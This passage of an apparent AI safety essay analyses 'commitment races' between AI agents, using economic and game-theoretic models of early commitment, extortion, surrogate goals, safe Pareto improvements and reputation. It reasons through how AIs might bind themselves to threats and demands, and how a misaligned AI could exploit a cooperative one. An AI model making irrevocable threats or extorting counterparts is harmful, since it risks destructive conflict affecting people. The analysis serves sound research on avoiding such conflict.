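When demand is certain, each firm does better to invest early whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest early and earn 11.0 each, although they would each earn 11.5 if both waited. When demand may be 5 higher or lower, each firm does better to wait whatever its rival does. When demand may vary by roughly 3.4 to 4 in either direction, each firm does best to match its rival, so both may wait, or both may invest early because each expects the other to.

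Dewit and Leahy call an early investment defensive when a firm makes it because its rival is investing early too. They cite a case from the titanium dioxide industry, where a typical plant took at least four years from decision to start-up. Kerr-McGee introduced investment plans before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its plans.

So uncertainty can stop a race between firms, but only if there is enough of it. Commitment races also differ from this model in what the parties are uncertain about. The firms are uncertain about demand, which neither of them controls and both will learn if they wait. An AI in a commitment race is mostly uncertain about the other AI. If it waits to see what the other has done, it may find that the other has committed, and it will then be the one that has to respond.

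### Why each agent still commits too early

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo grants that agents have a reason to wait, but he still expects them to commit "much sooner than would otherwise be optimal". He describes this as a collective action problem, in which each agent gains by committing earlier than would be best for everyone.

Suppose A and B take turns, and at each turn an agent can either commit to demanding 8 or keep thinking. A hasty commitment may contain a blunder that leaves both agents with nothing. The chance of avoiding a blunder is 10% at A's first turn, 30% at B's first turn, then 50%, 70% and finally 90% at A's third turn. Once one agent has committed, the other accepts 2, which it receives unless there was a blunder. If nobody commits, they get 5 each.

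At the last turn, A will commit, because a 90% chance of 8 is worth 7.2. B can foresee this, so B commits at the turn before, where committing is worth 5.6 to B and letting A go first is worth only 1.8. A can foresee that too, so A commits a turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first turn. There A commits despite a 90% chance of disaster, because committing is worth 0.8 and leaving the decision to B is worth 0.6. Together the agents expect 1 unit out of 10, even though neither has reasoned badly.

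This depends on A being almost certain about B. B might be an agent that never commits, in which case A could wait until the last turn and expect 7.2. A should therefore commit at the first turn only if it is more than 97% sure that B would otherwise commit next. At its second turn, when a commitment has a 50% chance of avoiding a blunder, A needs to be only 55% sure. The value of waiting therefore seems strong enough to prevent the most reckless commitments, but maybe not somewhat hasty ones. The game also doesn't reward patience, since B expects only 1.8 if it never commits and A commits at the last turn.

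Kokotajlo's reader also argued that the race is really about knowledge. An agent that is better at predicting the effects of its commitments can commit more easily, so more capable agents will usually win. Kokotajlo accepted that knowledge matters but denied that more knowledge always means more power. An agent that knows almost nothing can commit to going to war unless it gets its way, and a well-informed coward will then give in.

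A different objection is that an AI foolish enough to commit before thinking would fall for many other arguments for acting immediately, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. In the example with turns, A commits early because it has correctly predicted B, so it isn't foolish, and it could be very competent at everything else.

### Blunders and pre-emptive commitments

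An agent may commit early either by mistake or in order to come first. A blunder is a commitment that the agent would not have made if it had known more. Kokotajlo's two AIs blunder when they bind themselves to different definitions of bullying, because neither has considered that the other might use a different one. An agent commits pre-emptively so that its choice won't depend on the other agent's. It may know that there is more to learn, but it commits anyway because what it learned might persuade it to give way.

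More time to think prevents blunders but not pre-emptive commitments, because an agent makes those commitments to avoid the position of someone who has waited.

An AI could avoid blunders without waiting by making a conditional commitment, which leaves the details to be settled later. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested committing to a procedure for bargaining. The AI and its bargaining partner would first agree on a description of their situation, using whatever they knew when they met, and then apply a fair division rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The AI could commit to this immediately and still use what it learned later.

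The reader acknowledged that the AI would still have to decide in advance which division rules and procedures it would accept. It might leave out one it hadn't heard of but would have considered reasonable. Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be sensible, but wondered what would happen with an otherwise cooperative agent that didn't want to agree on a description. Several commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

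The reader then suggested an escape clause. The AI would follow its procedure unless the other side's reasons convinced a separate part of the AI that evaluated arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that the separate part wasn't a bully or a coward. It would have to consider general principles and natural points of agreement, because if it considered which response would bring the best results, the other side could convince it with a threat.

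Another reader had a similar idea, in which an AI refuses to give in to bullying but makes an exception if it has honestly overlooked something, but he saw a problem with timing. A car dealer can say that an offer expires if the buyer goes home to think, and an AI could likewise refuse to deal with anyone who takes more than ten steps of computation to answer. An agent facing such a deadline can use only what it has worked out beforehand. In acausal bargaining, the other side might simulate an agent for a hundred steps and never learn that it changed its mind on the next one.

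Conditional commitments also do little about pre-emption, because of DiGiovanni's worry that they invite high demands.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

The post on open-minded updatelessness, the source of the Alice and the predictor example, deals with a particularly bad form of ignorance. An agent may never have considered a possibility at all, as opposed to considering it and thinking it unlikely. If the agent has already bound itself to the policy that looked best, that policy may make no sense once the agent becomes aware of the possibility.

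Suppose Alice has only thought of predictors who respond to her policy. She commits to daring whatever happens, expecting every predictor to swerve and leave her with a payoff of 5. Then she sees a predictor dare, and it occurs to her that some predictors might dare regardless of her policy.

If Alice is closed-minded, she sticks to her policy, crashes, and loses 9. If she responds only to what she sees, she swerves and gets 1, but then any predictor can beat her by daring. If she is open-minded, she estimates how likely she *should* have thought such predictors were at the start, had she been aware of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that estimate. She ignores that she has just seen a predictor dare.

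With the payoffs used in earlier sections, she does better to swerve if her revised estimate is above 2/7. If she decides she should have given such predictors a 50% chance, she swerves. If she settles on 10%, she dares and crashes, and regards the crash as bad luck.

An open-minded agent therefore has less reason to fear thinking, because it can commit early and still correct for possibilities it missed. A reader suggested that Alice could do this more simply by reserving some probability from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. The authors agreed that this would make her more cautious but said it wouldn't tell her what to do when a specific new possibility occurred to her.

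An opponent can take advantage of this. Suppose a predictor who would normally respond to Alice's policy knows that she will settle on 50% if she sees anyone dare. He dares, which makes her aware of predictors who dare regardless of her policy, and she swerves. He gains from her new awareness even though he isn't that sort of predictor.

The post proves that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best given its revised estimates, and argues that the agent should accept the exploitation. Alice does no worse than if she had known about such predictors all along, because she would then have been willing to swerve from the start. Others can influence her only by telling her things she would have wanted to know.

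Kokotajlo objected that if agents revise their policies when they become aware of crazy strategies, others have a reason to commit to such strategies so that these agents will notice and adapt. He thought this was the commitment race again. He also asked why revising policies in this way was any better than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats would also have wanted to give in if they had known about the threats in advance.

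He did think it plausible that an agent's revised starting estimates would be harder to manipulate than its ordinary beliefs. If Alice has already thought of predictors who dare regardless, seeing one doesn't change her estimate of how common they are. An exploiter has to show her something new that raises this estimate enough to make her swerve. She is therefore much safer if she can judge how common such predictors are, and doesn't overestimate this because one is in front of her.

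### Two updateless agents

When both drivers in Chicken are updateless, both may be unwilling to respond to the other. They then in effect choose simultaneously, like the two blindfolded drivers.

If each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will dare, each expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and lose 9. Learning everything about each other before the crash would make no difference, because each has decided not to act on what it learns.

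Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. An updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the hard part is deciding how far to let actions depend on information, since others may exploit that dependence.

Soto explains why it doesn't work for an agent to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence the agent through it. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent has in effect chosen its policy in advance.

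Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on the odds being right. Such gamblers can have the highest expected winnings and still be less likely to last than more cautious ones. Agents that respond to new information may similarly outlast those that don't, which would make pre-emptive commitments rarer over time. But responsive agents may also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them, and Soto doesn't know which effect would be larger.

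Dai noticed another possible way out in an online discussion from 2009. An agent may want to think as little as possible before committing, to get ahead of its opponent. But if its opponent reasons the same way, then when the agent decides to think less, its opponent does too. In the example with 10 units, the agent should then compare the 0 each gets if both rush with the 5 each gets if both wait. This removes similar agents' motive to pre-empt each other. It doesn't help an agent whose opponents reason differently, and Dai thought it would be very hard to decide on this basis how long to let an AI think.

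### Studying bargaining before adversaries

Kokotajlo's precaution of not thinking in detail about hostile agents is meant to let an AI learn without becoming the second mover. The AI would find and adopt a way of bargaining with good properties before it considered any particular adversary.

Waiting for more information before committing could have prevented the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs. An AI can study bargaining in general, without thinking about any particular opponent, and discover that there are at least two respectable definitions of a fair division. It could then commit to a policy more tolerant than insisting on a single definition.

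It is hard for an agent to know which thoughts are safe. Soto points out that even considering a game's basic incentives tells an agent something about what the other player will do. An AI that studies Chicken in general terms will soon realise that simple agents have a reason to dare, and if it is inclined to yield, this realisation may be enough to make it yield. Soto thinks AIs might learn to recognise kinds of thinking that are usually safe, but is unsure whether they would do so before getting caught in a race.

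Postponement may also rule out learning the most useful facts. The right policy for Alice depends on how common crazy predictors are, and she can't learn that from general theory. An AI that postpones this question has to choose a policy that does fairly well whatever the answer is, and others can still commit while it waits. Postponement seems most useful for an AI that has time to spare and hasn't yet learned much about its rivals, so the AI would have to adopt it early, perhaps because its developers built it that way.

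### Agreements that depend on uncertainty

Waiting also has a drawback when two sides could both gain from an agreement that they would no longer make once they knew how things had turned out. Insurance is the standard example, since nobody will insure a house that has already burned down. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that some agreements about the future are like this.

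In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both countries value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so this gamble is worth the same to either country as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to share the 10,000 units instead, 100 units each would make them as well off as the gamble does, leaving a surplus of 9,800, or 98% of the total.

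The surplus shrinks as one country pulls ahead. It is 60% of the total when one country has a 90% chance of winning, and 37% when it has a 95% chance. Suppose the odds are even today, and both countries know that tomorrow they will learn which of them has a 95% chance. If they wait, the surplus will fall from 98% to 37%. Forethought shows that waiting never increases the expected surplus, even if the odds are already uneven. The leading country may want to hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it enough of the surplus to make an early agreement worthwhile for both.

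The gain from sharing depends heavily on how the two sides value resources. If each side valued every additional unit equally, an even chance of getting 10,000 units would be worth about as much to it as a guaranteed 5,000, and sharing would gain them nothing. Some AIs might have values like that.

Forethought also recognises that early agreements can be unwise. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for very little. To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can sign away, at 10% for example. The parties could also make another kind of conditional commitment, agreeing that a future AI model will cancel the deal if it finds that one party misjudged the terms given what that party could have known at the time. Merely regretting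 the outcome wouldn't be grounds for cancelling it.

An agreement may not last, because a country that becomes confident of winning will want to break it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement once, or that AI systems they build together could enforce it. They could also make a shorter agreement and renegotiate later, though each might then race to be in the stronger position when it expired.

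Forethought's argument supports negotiating early, but not committing to a demand before negotiations begin, because the surplus comes from an agreement both sides accept. Still, at even odds, each country would prefer anything above 1% of the resources to no agreement, so a country that had already bound itself to demanding 90% could reasonably expect the other to accept the remaining 10%. The gains from agreeing are therefore largest when a country can also claim the most by committing to a demand first.

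## How much harm a clash would do

Refusal rules, blindfolds and patience all leave some chance that two agents will bind themselves to incompatible demands. *The Commitment Races problem* describes the result as an all-out war that neither side can stop. But the harm from a clash depends on how much damage the agents can do to each other, and on whether they have arranged in advance for a less destructive outcome.

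### Power and bargaining position

One of Kokotajlo's readers agreed with most of his post but doubted that the problem was very important, because no one should concede more to a threat than they would lose if it were carried out. Suppose B can get 100 units by ignoring A, and A's worst retaliation would reduce that by 5. B then has no reason to accept less than 95, however early A commits. An agent much weaker than B can't do B much harm, and a much stronger one needs little from B. The reader concluded that blackmail matters mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both conditions unlikely. The main exception was acausal bargaining between universes, which the reader doubted was real.

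*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* similarly argues that a superintelligence able to take whatever it wants from humanity has no reason to bargain for a share.

Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is very useful, and perhaps more desirable than bargaining power. He also granted that one AI on Earth might get so far ahead, and credible commitments might be so hard to make, that bargaining would hardly matter. But he thought the problem would remain, because agents that can commit may still do so, and would still be under pressure to do it too early. He thought acausal bargaining would be a worry even if one AI dominated the Earth.

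The reader's limit applies to clashes as well as concessions. If A can do B at most 5 units of harm, B loses at most 5 units when A carries out its threat. So the objection works well where power is very unequal and the weaker side can't do much damage.

It works less well if the weaker side can do a lot of damage with few resources. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power*, observed that a delinquent needs only an hour and a box of matches to burn down a house that took years of labour to build. He thought a country could destroy more with twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons than it could create with the same amount of foreign investment. An agent too weak to seize anything may therefore still be able to make a serious threat.

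A threat is also less risky to make when carrying it out would do less harm to whoever made it. In an example from *the game theory of blackmail*, if the victim gives in, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1. If the threat is carried out, each loses 10. The blackmailer should make the threat only if the chance that the victim will give in is above about 91%. If the blackmailer would lose 1 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, any chance above 50% would be enough.

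### Descending offers

Two agents could agree in advance on a less harmful way to disagree. Yudkowsky's 2013 version of the refusal rule, which doesn't use dice, can work this way. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each step down the list lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the other side's by 1. They then settle on an outcome that appears on both lists.

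Suppose A and B have 200 units to divide. A thinks each should get 100, while B thinks it should get 106 and A 94.

| Steps down each list | A's list (A gets, B gets) | B's list (A gets, B gets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100 | 94, 106 |
| 2 | 96, 98 | 92, 102 |
| 4 | 92, 96 | 90, 98 |
| 6 | 88, 94 | 88, 94 |

They meet at 88 for A and 94 for B, and lose 18 units, or 9% of the total. B would have got 100 by accepting A's view of fairness, and A would have got 94 by accepting B's, so neither gains by disagreeing. If B had claimed 110 instead of 106, they would have met at 80 for A and 90 for B.

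The lists would waste less if each step took a tenth as much from the other side as from the agent making the list, instead of half as much. They would then meet at about 93.3 and 99.3 and lose less than 4%. But B would lose less than half a unit by raising its claim to 110, so it would have little reason to be honest.

Under the refusal rule with dice, A would accept B's demand for 106 about 94% of the time. A and B would lose less on average than the 9% in the table, but they would lose everything whenever A refused. If failing to agree means war, a small but certain loss is probably better than that risk.

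Yudkowsky lets an agent stop its list if the outcomes become too lopsided, and then act as it would have without any deal. Agents with very different ideas of fairness can therefore still clash.

### The pie rule

The April 2025 post proposes something similar for AIs that have already committed without seeing each other's demands. An AI that demands 51% of a pie also commits to destroy anything above 49% that the other side takes. It then destroys another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%.

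If two such AIs meet, each can take 50% at first. Each then destroys one point of the other's share, leaving both with 49%. Both are now two points short of their demands, so each destroys another point, leaving both with 48%. Both are then three points short, so each destroys another half a point. The process settles at 47% each. Together they have lost 6% of the pie, three times the two-point overlap between their demands.

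Other equal demands also lose three times the overlap:

| Each side demands | Each side ends with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66⅔% | 0% | 100% |

In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60%. The rule would leave each with 20%, which is better than a war but worse than the 40% either could have had by yielding.

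The additional punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from a counterpart that asked for only 30%, and 49% from one that demanded 51%. In each case, no other demand would have got it more. With the additional punishment, it would get only 28% against the second counterpart, which would get 9%.

A more modest AI that demanded 49% would get 49% from the second counterpart. It would get 49% plus about half of the remaining 21% from the first, because the post adds backup commitments for sharing anything left unclaimed. Demanding 70% is therefore worthwhile only if about two-thirds of counterparts ask for 30%.

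The outcome depends on how harshly the AIs punish. If each destroyed a full point for every point it was short, even two demands for 51% would end with nothing left. At least in this example, neither has a reason to be the harsher one. If only one punished at the full rate, it would end with 45% and the other with 43%, both less than 47%. But they choose their rates without seeing each other's, and two AIs that both err towards harshness could destroy the whole pie over a trivial disagreement.

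### Safe Pareto improvements

The procedures so far penalize each side for demanding too much. A safe Pareto improvement keeps the demands the same but makes a clash less harmful. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than without the change, whatever the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

Suppose two countries, A and B, are about to fight over territory worth 10 units. War would destroy 4 units of value, and A would win 70% of the time. On average, war is worth 4.2 to A and 1.8 to B. If they draw lots instead, with a 70% chance that A gets the territory, the lottery is worth 7 to A and 3 to B. Both are better off, and neither has had to lower its demands.

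But the two sides may not agree on the odds. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that each side may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances of winning, and have no way to check. Any division that gave A between 4.2 and 8.2 units would also be better for both sides than war, so A could insist on 8.2 and B on leaving A with 4.2. The agents would then be bargaining over how to improve on the failure of their bargaining, which is the selection problem.

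Another safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal. An AI designs its successor to care about something that doesn't otherwise matter, such as preventing anyone from printing a certain long number, and to care about it slightly more than about the AI's original goal. An extortionist can then threaten to print the number instead of threatening to hurt people. If the successor is equally likely to give in to either threat, and printing the number is easier than hurting people, the extortionist will prefer to threaten that. If the successor refuses, the extortionist prints the number, which hurts nobody.

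The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such methods are unusually robust. They don't require agents to agree on what is fair, and they don't weaken either side's bargaining position, as long as the demands stay the same.

### When agents would choose to renegotiate

Everyone may be better off if all agents adopt a safe Pareto improvement, but it doesn't follow that each will want to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each would. It studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the paper's example, two AI assistants each pick one of three slots for a meeting, and neither gets anything unless they pick the same one. Meeting in the first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses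 these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each.

Each player may expect the other to submit a program that gives way to anyone who always insists on their favourite slot. The best response to such a program is one that always insists. If both players do this, the meeting doesn't happen and both get nothing, even though their programs could read each other perfectly.

A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as a default and works out what the two players' defaults would do against each other. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it switches to that improvement. It follows its default against a program that doesn't renegotiate. In this game, two insistent players could use renegotiation programs to fall back on slot 3 and get 1 each.

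DiGiovanni and his co-authors proved that a player expects to do at least as well by adding renegotiation to whichever program it was going to use. The proof requires the player to be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

Letting each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept partly solves the selection problem. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap. A program's offer has to depend on the other program, because an outcome that helps against a stubborn counterpart might replace a better one against a flexible counterpart. Under similar assumptions, players are willing to offer sets that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player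 without hurting the other. This guaranteed minimum is 1 each in the scheduling game. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, it is also 1 each in Chicken, instead of −9.

A player can safely offer this fallback because it gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. A more generous fallback might encourage the other side to hold out for it.

The guarantee is valuable when a clash means war, but it doesn't help players in the ultimatum game. One efficient way to divide $10 is for the other player to take all of it, so each player's guaranteed minimum is zero, the same as they get from a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can't always count on more than the minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

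The proofs assume that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and submit their programs simultaneously. Simultaneous submission is a reasonable model of a clash, since agents clash when each commits before learning what the other has done. But it leaves out the chance to influence the other agent by committing first, which is what starts a race.

### Why one side might opt out

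DiGiovanni had already raised an objection to Yudkowsky's lists that also applies to safe Pareto improvements. He imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down without a fight, and doesn't mind conflict very much. Clippy refuses to agree to a procedure that would make conflict less harmful, because Friendly would then have less to fear from a clash and might demand more.

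Suppose Clippy demands 8 units out of 10, gets nothing from a clash, and thinks Friendly is 90% likely to yield. Opting out of the procedure is then worth 7.2 units to Clippy. If the procedure gave Clippy 2 units after a clash, taking part would be worth 7.4, as long as Friendly were still 90% likely to yield. But if taking part lowered that chance below about 87%, Clippy would do better to opt out.

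Clippy's worry is reasonable, because making clashes less harmful can leave everyone worse off. In the population model used earlier, 60% of agents commit to demanding 8 when a clash gives them nothing, and the average payoff is 3.2. If the share of committed agents stayed the same, giving each side 2 units after a clash would raise the average to 3.92. But an agent also gets 2 by yielding, so committing no longer carries any risk. Every agent then commits and gets 2.

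This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares a program with the same program plus a fallback and doesn't cover how the fallback might change the demands agents choose in the first place. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that the harm a conflict would do can also change the way cautious players respond to toughness. If conflict would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, toughness by one side makes the other more inclined to be tough. Otherwise, it makes the other more inclined to back down.

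Friendly could answer Clippy's worry by committing not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if it opts out. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than other commitments, because Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have done with different beliefs. Many things could have influenced Friendly's decision in the meantime. Friendly might also learn something about Clippy from its choice to take part, and change its demand as a result.

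The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda distinguishes two versions of the commitment. In one, called participation independence, an AI makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in renegotiation, and a counterpart that can read the AI's code can check this. In DiGiovanni's example of demands for 50% and 80%, each program's demand would be the same in both cases. If both programs renegotiate, they still clash, but they fall back on fighting for control without the doomsday device.

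Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires the AI to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its counterpart wouldn't take part. An AI would violate this if it demanded 60% from everyone only because it expected most of them to take part, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. Its code would show only the 60%, so a counterpart would have to know how the AI or its developers chose that number to detect the violation.

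It is unclear whether the stricter version, foreknowledge independence, is necessary. In the simultaneous games that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, participation independence is enough if their assumptions about beliefs also hold. But some researchers consider the stricter version important. If an AI makes the same demands it would have made without the safeguard, the safeguard won't increase the chance of clashes with AIs that opt out.

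### How early commitments could rule out the safeguards

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming confidence, and it is still examining several gaps in the theory. The 2024 algorithm offers its fallback even to counterparts that bargain harder because of it, so they have little to lose by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to those that don't seems to fix this, but nobody has confirmed that the proof still works. Agents may also avoid studying each other closely, for fear of exploitation, and judge each other by simple signs instead. An AI that chooses not to use safe Pareto improvements might then bargain harder with anyone known to use them. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but this also needs checking.

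Even if the theory is right, AIs or their developers could make the safeguards impossible to use. An AI that has bound itself to carry out a threat no matter what can't later agree to a simulated war. Developers could also cause the problem by accident, for example by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. It also includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such safeguards.

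Developers may have to give an AI a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the surrogate goal cares about threats against it, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. If its developers settle its demands first and add the surrogate goal later, they can demand more, knowing that any threats will target something they don't care about. A counterpart that suspects this may threaten what the developers do care about instead.

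## Reputation across many counterparts

Most of the bargains discussed so far happen only once. An agent that deals with many others has another reason not to yield, because those who learn that it gave way may make demands of their own. Kokotajlo grants that this protects even a narrow consequentialist in ordinary life. The strength of the protection depends on how much the agent would lose in a fight and how many later demands the fight would prevent.

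### When resisting pays

Suppose a target loses 2 by meeting a demand and 6 by fighting. If nobody will ever make another demand, the target should yield. If more demands would follow, fighting still loses it 4 more than yielding now, but saves it 2 for each later demand that the fight deters. The target therefore does better by fighting if that deters more than two later demands. If fighting loses it 1,000, the extra loss is 998, and the fight has to deter more than 499.

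Later demands may never come. Suppose yielding to a demand costs 2, each encounter has the same chance of being followed by another, and resisting once would deter every later demand. If a fight costs 6, the target should resist when the chance of another encounter is above two in three. If a fight costs 1,000, that chance has to be above 99.8%.

As in the earlier blackmail example, bullying stops benefiting the bully once enough targets resist. But this argument assumes that others will take one refusal as a sign that more will follow, an assumption economists found surprisingly hard to justify.

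### The chain-store problem

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of many towns, one town after another. Each competitor sees what happened in earlier towns. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the game with general payoffs, for which these numbers are an example:

| In each town | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
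|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

A fight costs the store 1, and keeping out a later competitor gains it 2, so fighting in the first town seems worthwhile if it scares off even one other competitor. But in the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will give way, and the competitor, knowing this, will enter. Fighting in the next-to-last town can't change that, so the store gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters. By this argument, an AI that knew it would face exactly 1,000 demands should yield to all of them.

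Kreps and Wilson avoided this conclusion by adding a small chance that the store is tough, meaning it would rather fight than give way. Competitors can't tell a tough store from an ordinary one. If the store gives way, it proves it is ordinary, and everyone enters from then on. An ordinary store with many towns still to defend will therefore fight, and competitors who expect this stay out.

Suppose the chance that the store is tough is one in ten. Nobody enters while four or more towns remain. The end of the game then goes as follows:

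1. With three towns left, an ordinary store would fight one time in three. Counting tough stores, the competitor faces a 40% chance of a fight, so entering is worth 0.1 on average, and it enters.
2. If the store fights, the chance that it is tough rises to 25%, because tough stores account for 10 of every 40 fights. The next competitor expects a fight half the time. It is indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time.
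3. If that competitor enters and the store fights again, the chance that it is tough rises to 50%. The last competitor is also indifferent. If it enters, an ordinary store gives way.

With these payoffs, a one in 1,000 chance of toughness is enough to keep competitors out while at least ten towns remain, and a one in a million chance is enough while at least twenty remain.

The store can keep competitors out even if they all know that it is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. The store might then fight one competitor to impress the others, and that possibility is enough to keep each of them out. Kreps and Wilson credit this point to Paul Milgrom, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) works it out.

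These models are more encouraging than the earlier population model, in which refusers suffered losses to maintain a deterrent that mostly benefited others, because nobody could recognise a refuser. The store has a visible record, so it benefits from its own fights. A few agents that truly prefer to fight also let many ordinary agents pass as tough.

### A reputation for carrying out threats

Agents that make threats can build reputations too. Suppose a threatener would lose 6 units by carrying out a threat against a target that refuses, and would gain 2 from each later target that yields. Carrying out the threat is then worthwhile if it persuades more than three later targets to yield. An agent that threatens many others may therefore punish a refusal that it would ignore in a one-off encounter.

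Kreps and Wilson also studied a store that repeatedly faces the same competitor, when either side might be tough. Each side now has a reputation to protect, and they end up playing Chicken. In each round, each side has a small chance of giving in, and whichever gives in first loses the remaining rounds. They may fight even if it is almost certain from the start that fighting will lose them both money in the short run.

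A small difference in reputation may also grow. According to *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, which reports evidence from a survey experiment, A may become less resolved when it starts to believe that B is more resolved. B may then become more resolved because it expects A to back down. If so, agents have a reason to establish a tough reputation before others do, and this competition is a slower kind of commitment race.

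### When both sides may be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes bargaining in which either side may be stubborn. A stubborn agent always demands a certain share and never accepts less. A flexible agent can pretend to be stubborn, but once it drops the pretence, it accepts the other's demand almost immediately. Two flexible agents therefore hold out, each hoping the other will give in first.

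Suppose A and B each demand 60% of a pie that loses 1% of its value every day, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. In equilibrium, each gives in at a rate of 2% a day, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. An agent that waits a day loses 1% of the 40% it could have by conceding, but has a 2% chance of getting 20 percentage points more. The loss and the expected gain are both 0.4% of the pie.

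A flexible agent averages 40% of the pie, no more than it would have got by yielding on the first day. Delay destroys the other 20%. Any flexible agent would give in within about 230 days, so if neither side has by then, both are stubborn and will never agree. This happens once in 10,000 bargains.

A more modest demand strengthens an agent's position. If B demands 50% and A still demands 60%, A gives in immediately about 60% of the time. A then averages 50% and B about 46%, so they lose only 4% of the pie to delay. If the chance of being stubborn were one in a million instead of one in 100, A would give in immediately 94% of the time. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubborn agents become rare. If there are also many different stubborn demands to imitate, two equally patient agents each end up with about half.

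In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory and found that people did imitate the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

The result is reassuring only if stubborn agents are rare. If each side has a 30% chance of being stubborn, 9% of bargains with incompatible demands never end in agreement. People mostly have to pretend to be stubborn and can stop when holding out hurts them too much, but an AI that can bind itself might actually become stubborn.

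### Goliath's curse

A target may also resist because it expects further demands from the same challenger. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses this to explain why compellent threats, which are meant to make a target change the status quo, often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents.

Suppose again that a target loses 2 by meeting a demand and 6 by fighting. If the target expects that yielding will bring three more demands like the first, it expects to lose 8 in total by yielding, so it will fight. The challenger could still avoid a fight by offering the target more than 2 in compensation. But if the challenger thinks the target expects only one more demand, it will estimate the target's loss from yielding at 4 and see no need to offer anything. Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate their targets' concern for reputation,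 and so to offer too little compensation or demand too much.

His example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded a naval base, several islands and a new border. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point going over a map and asking "would you perhaps give up this island?" Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than the Soviets had first demanded, but the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

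Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the source of these facts, also offers a simpler explanation that fits them. A stronger challenger has reason to make larger and riskier demands, whether or not the target cares about its reputation. Challengers also ask for less when they think a target is highly resolved, which makes their threats more likely to succeed. A tough reputation may therefore make the demands on an agent smaller without ending them.

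Another explanation, from Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, is that targets fear punishment even if they comply. The more credible a strong state's threat, the harder it is to believe the state's promise to leave the target alone afterwards.

*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) provides better evidence for the role of future demands. It examines more than 200 threats and finds that targets gave in more often to challengers with limited ability to challenge them again.

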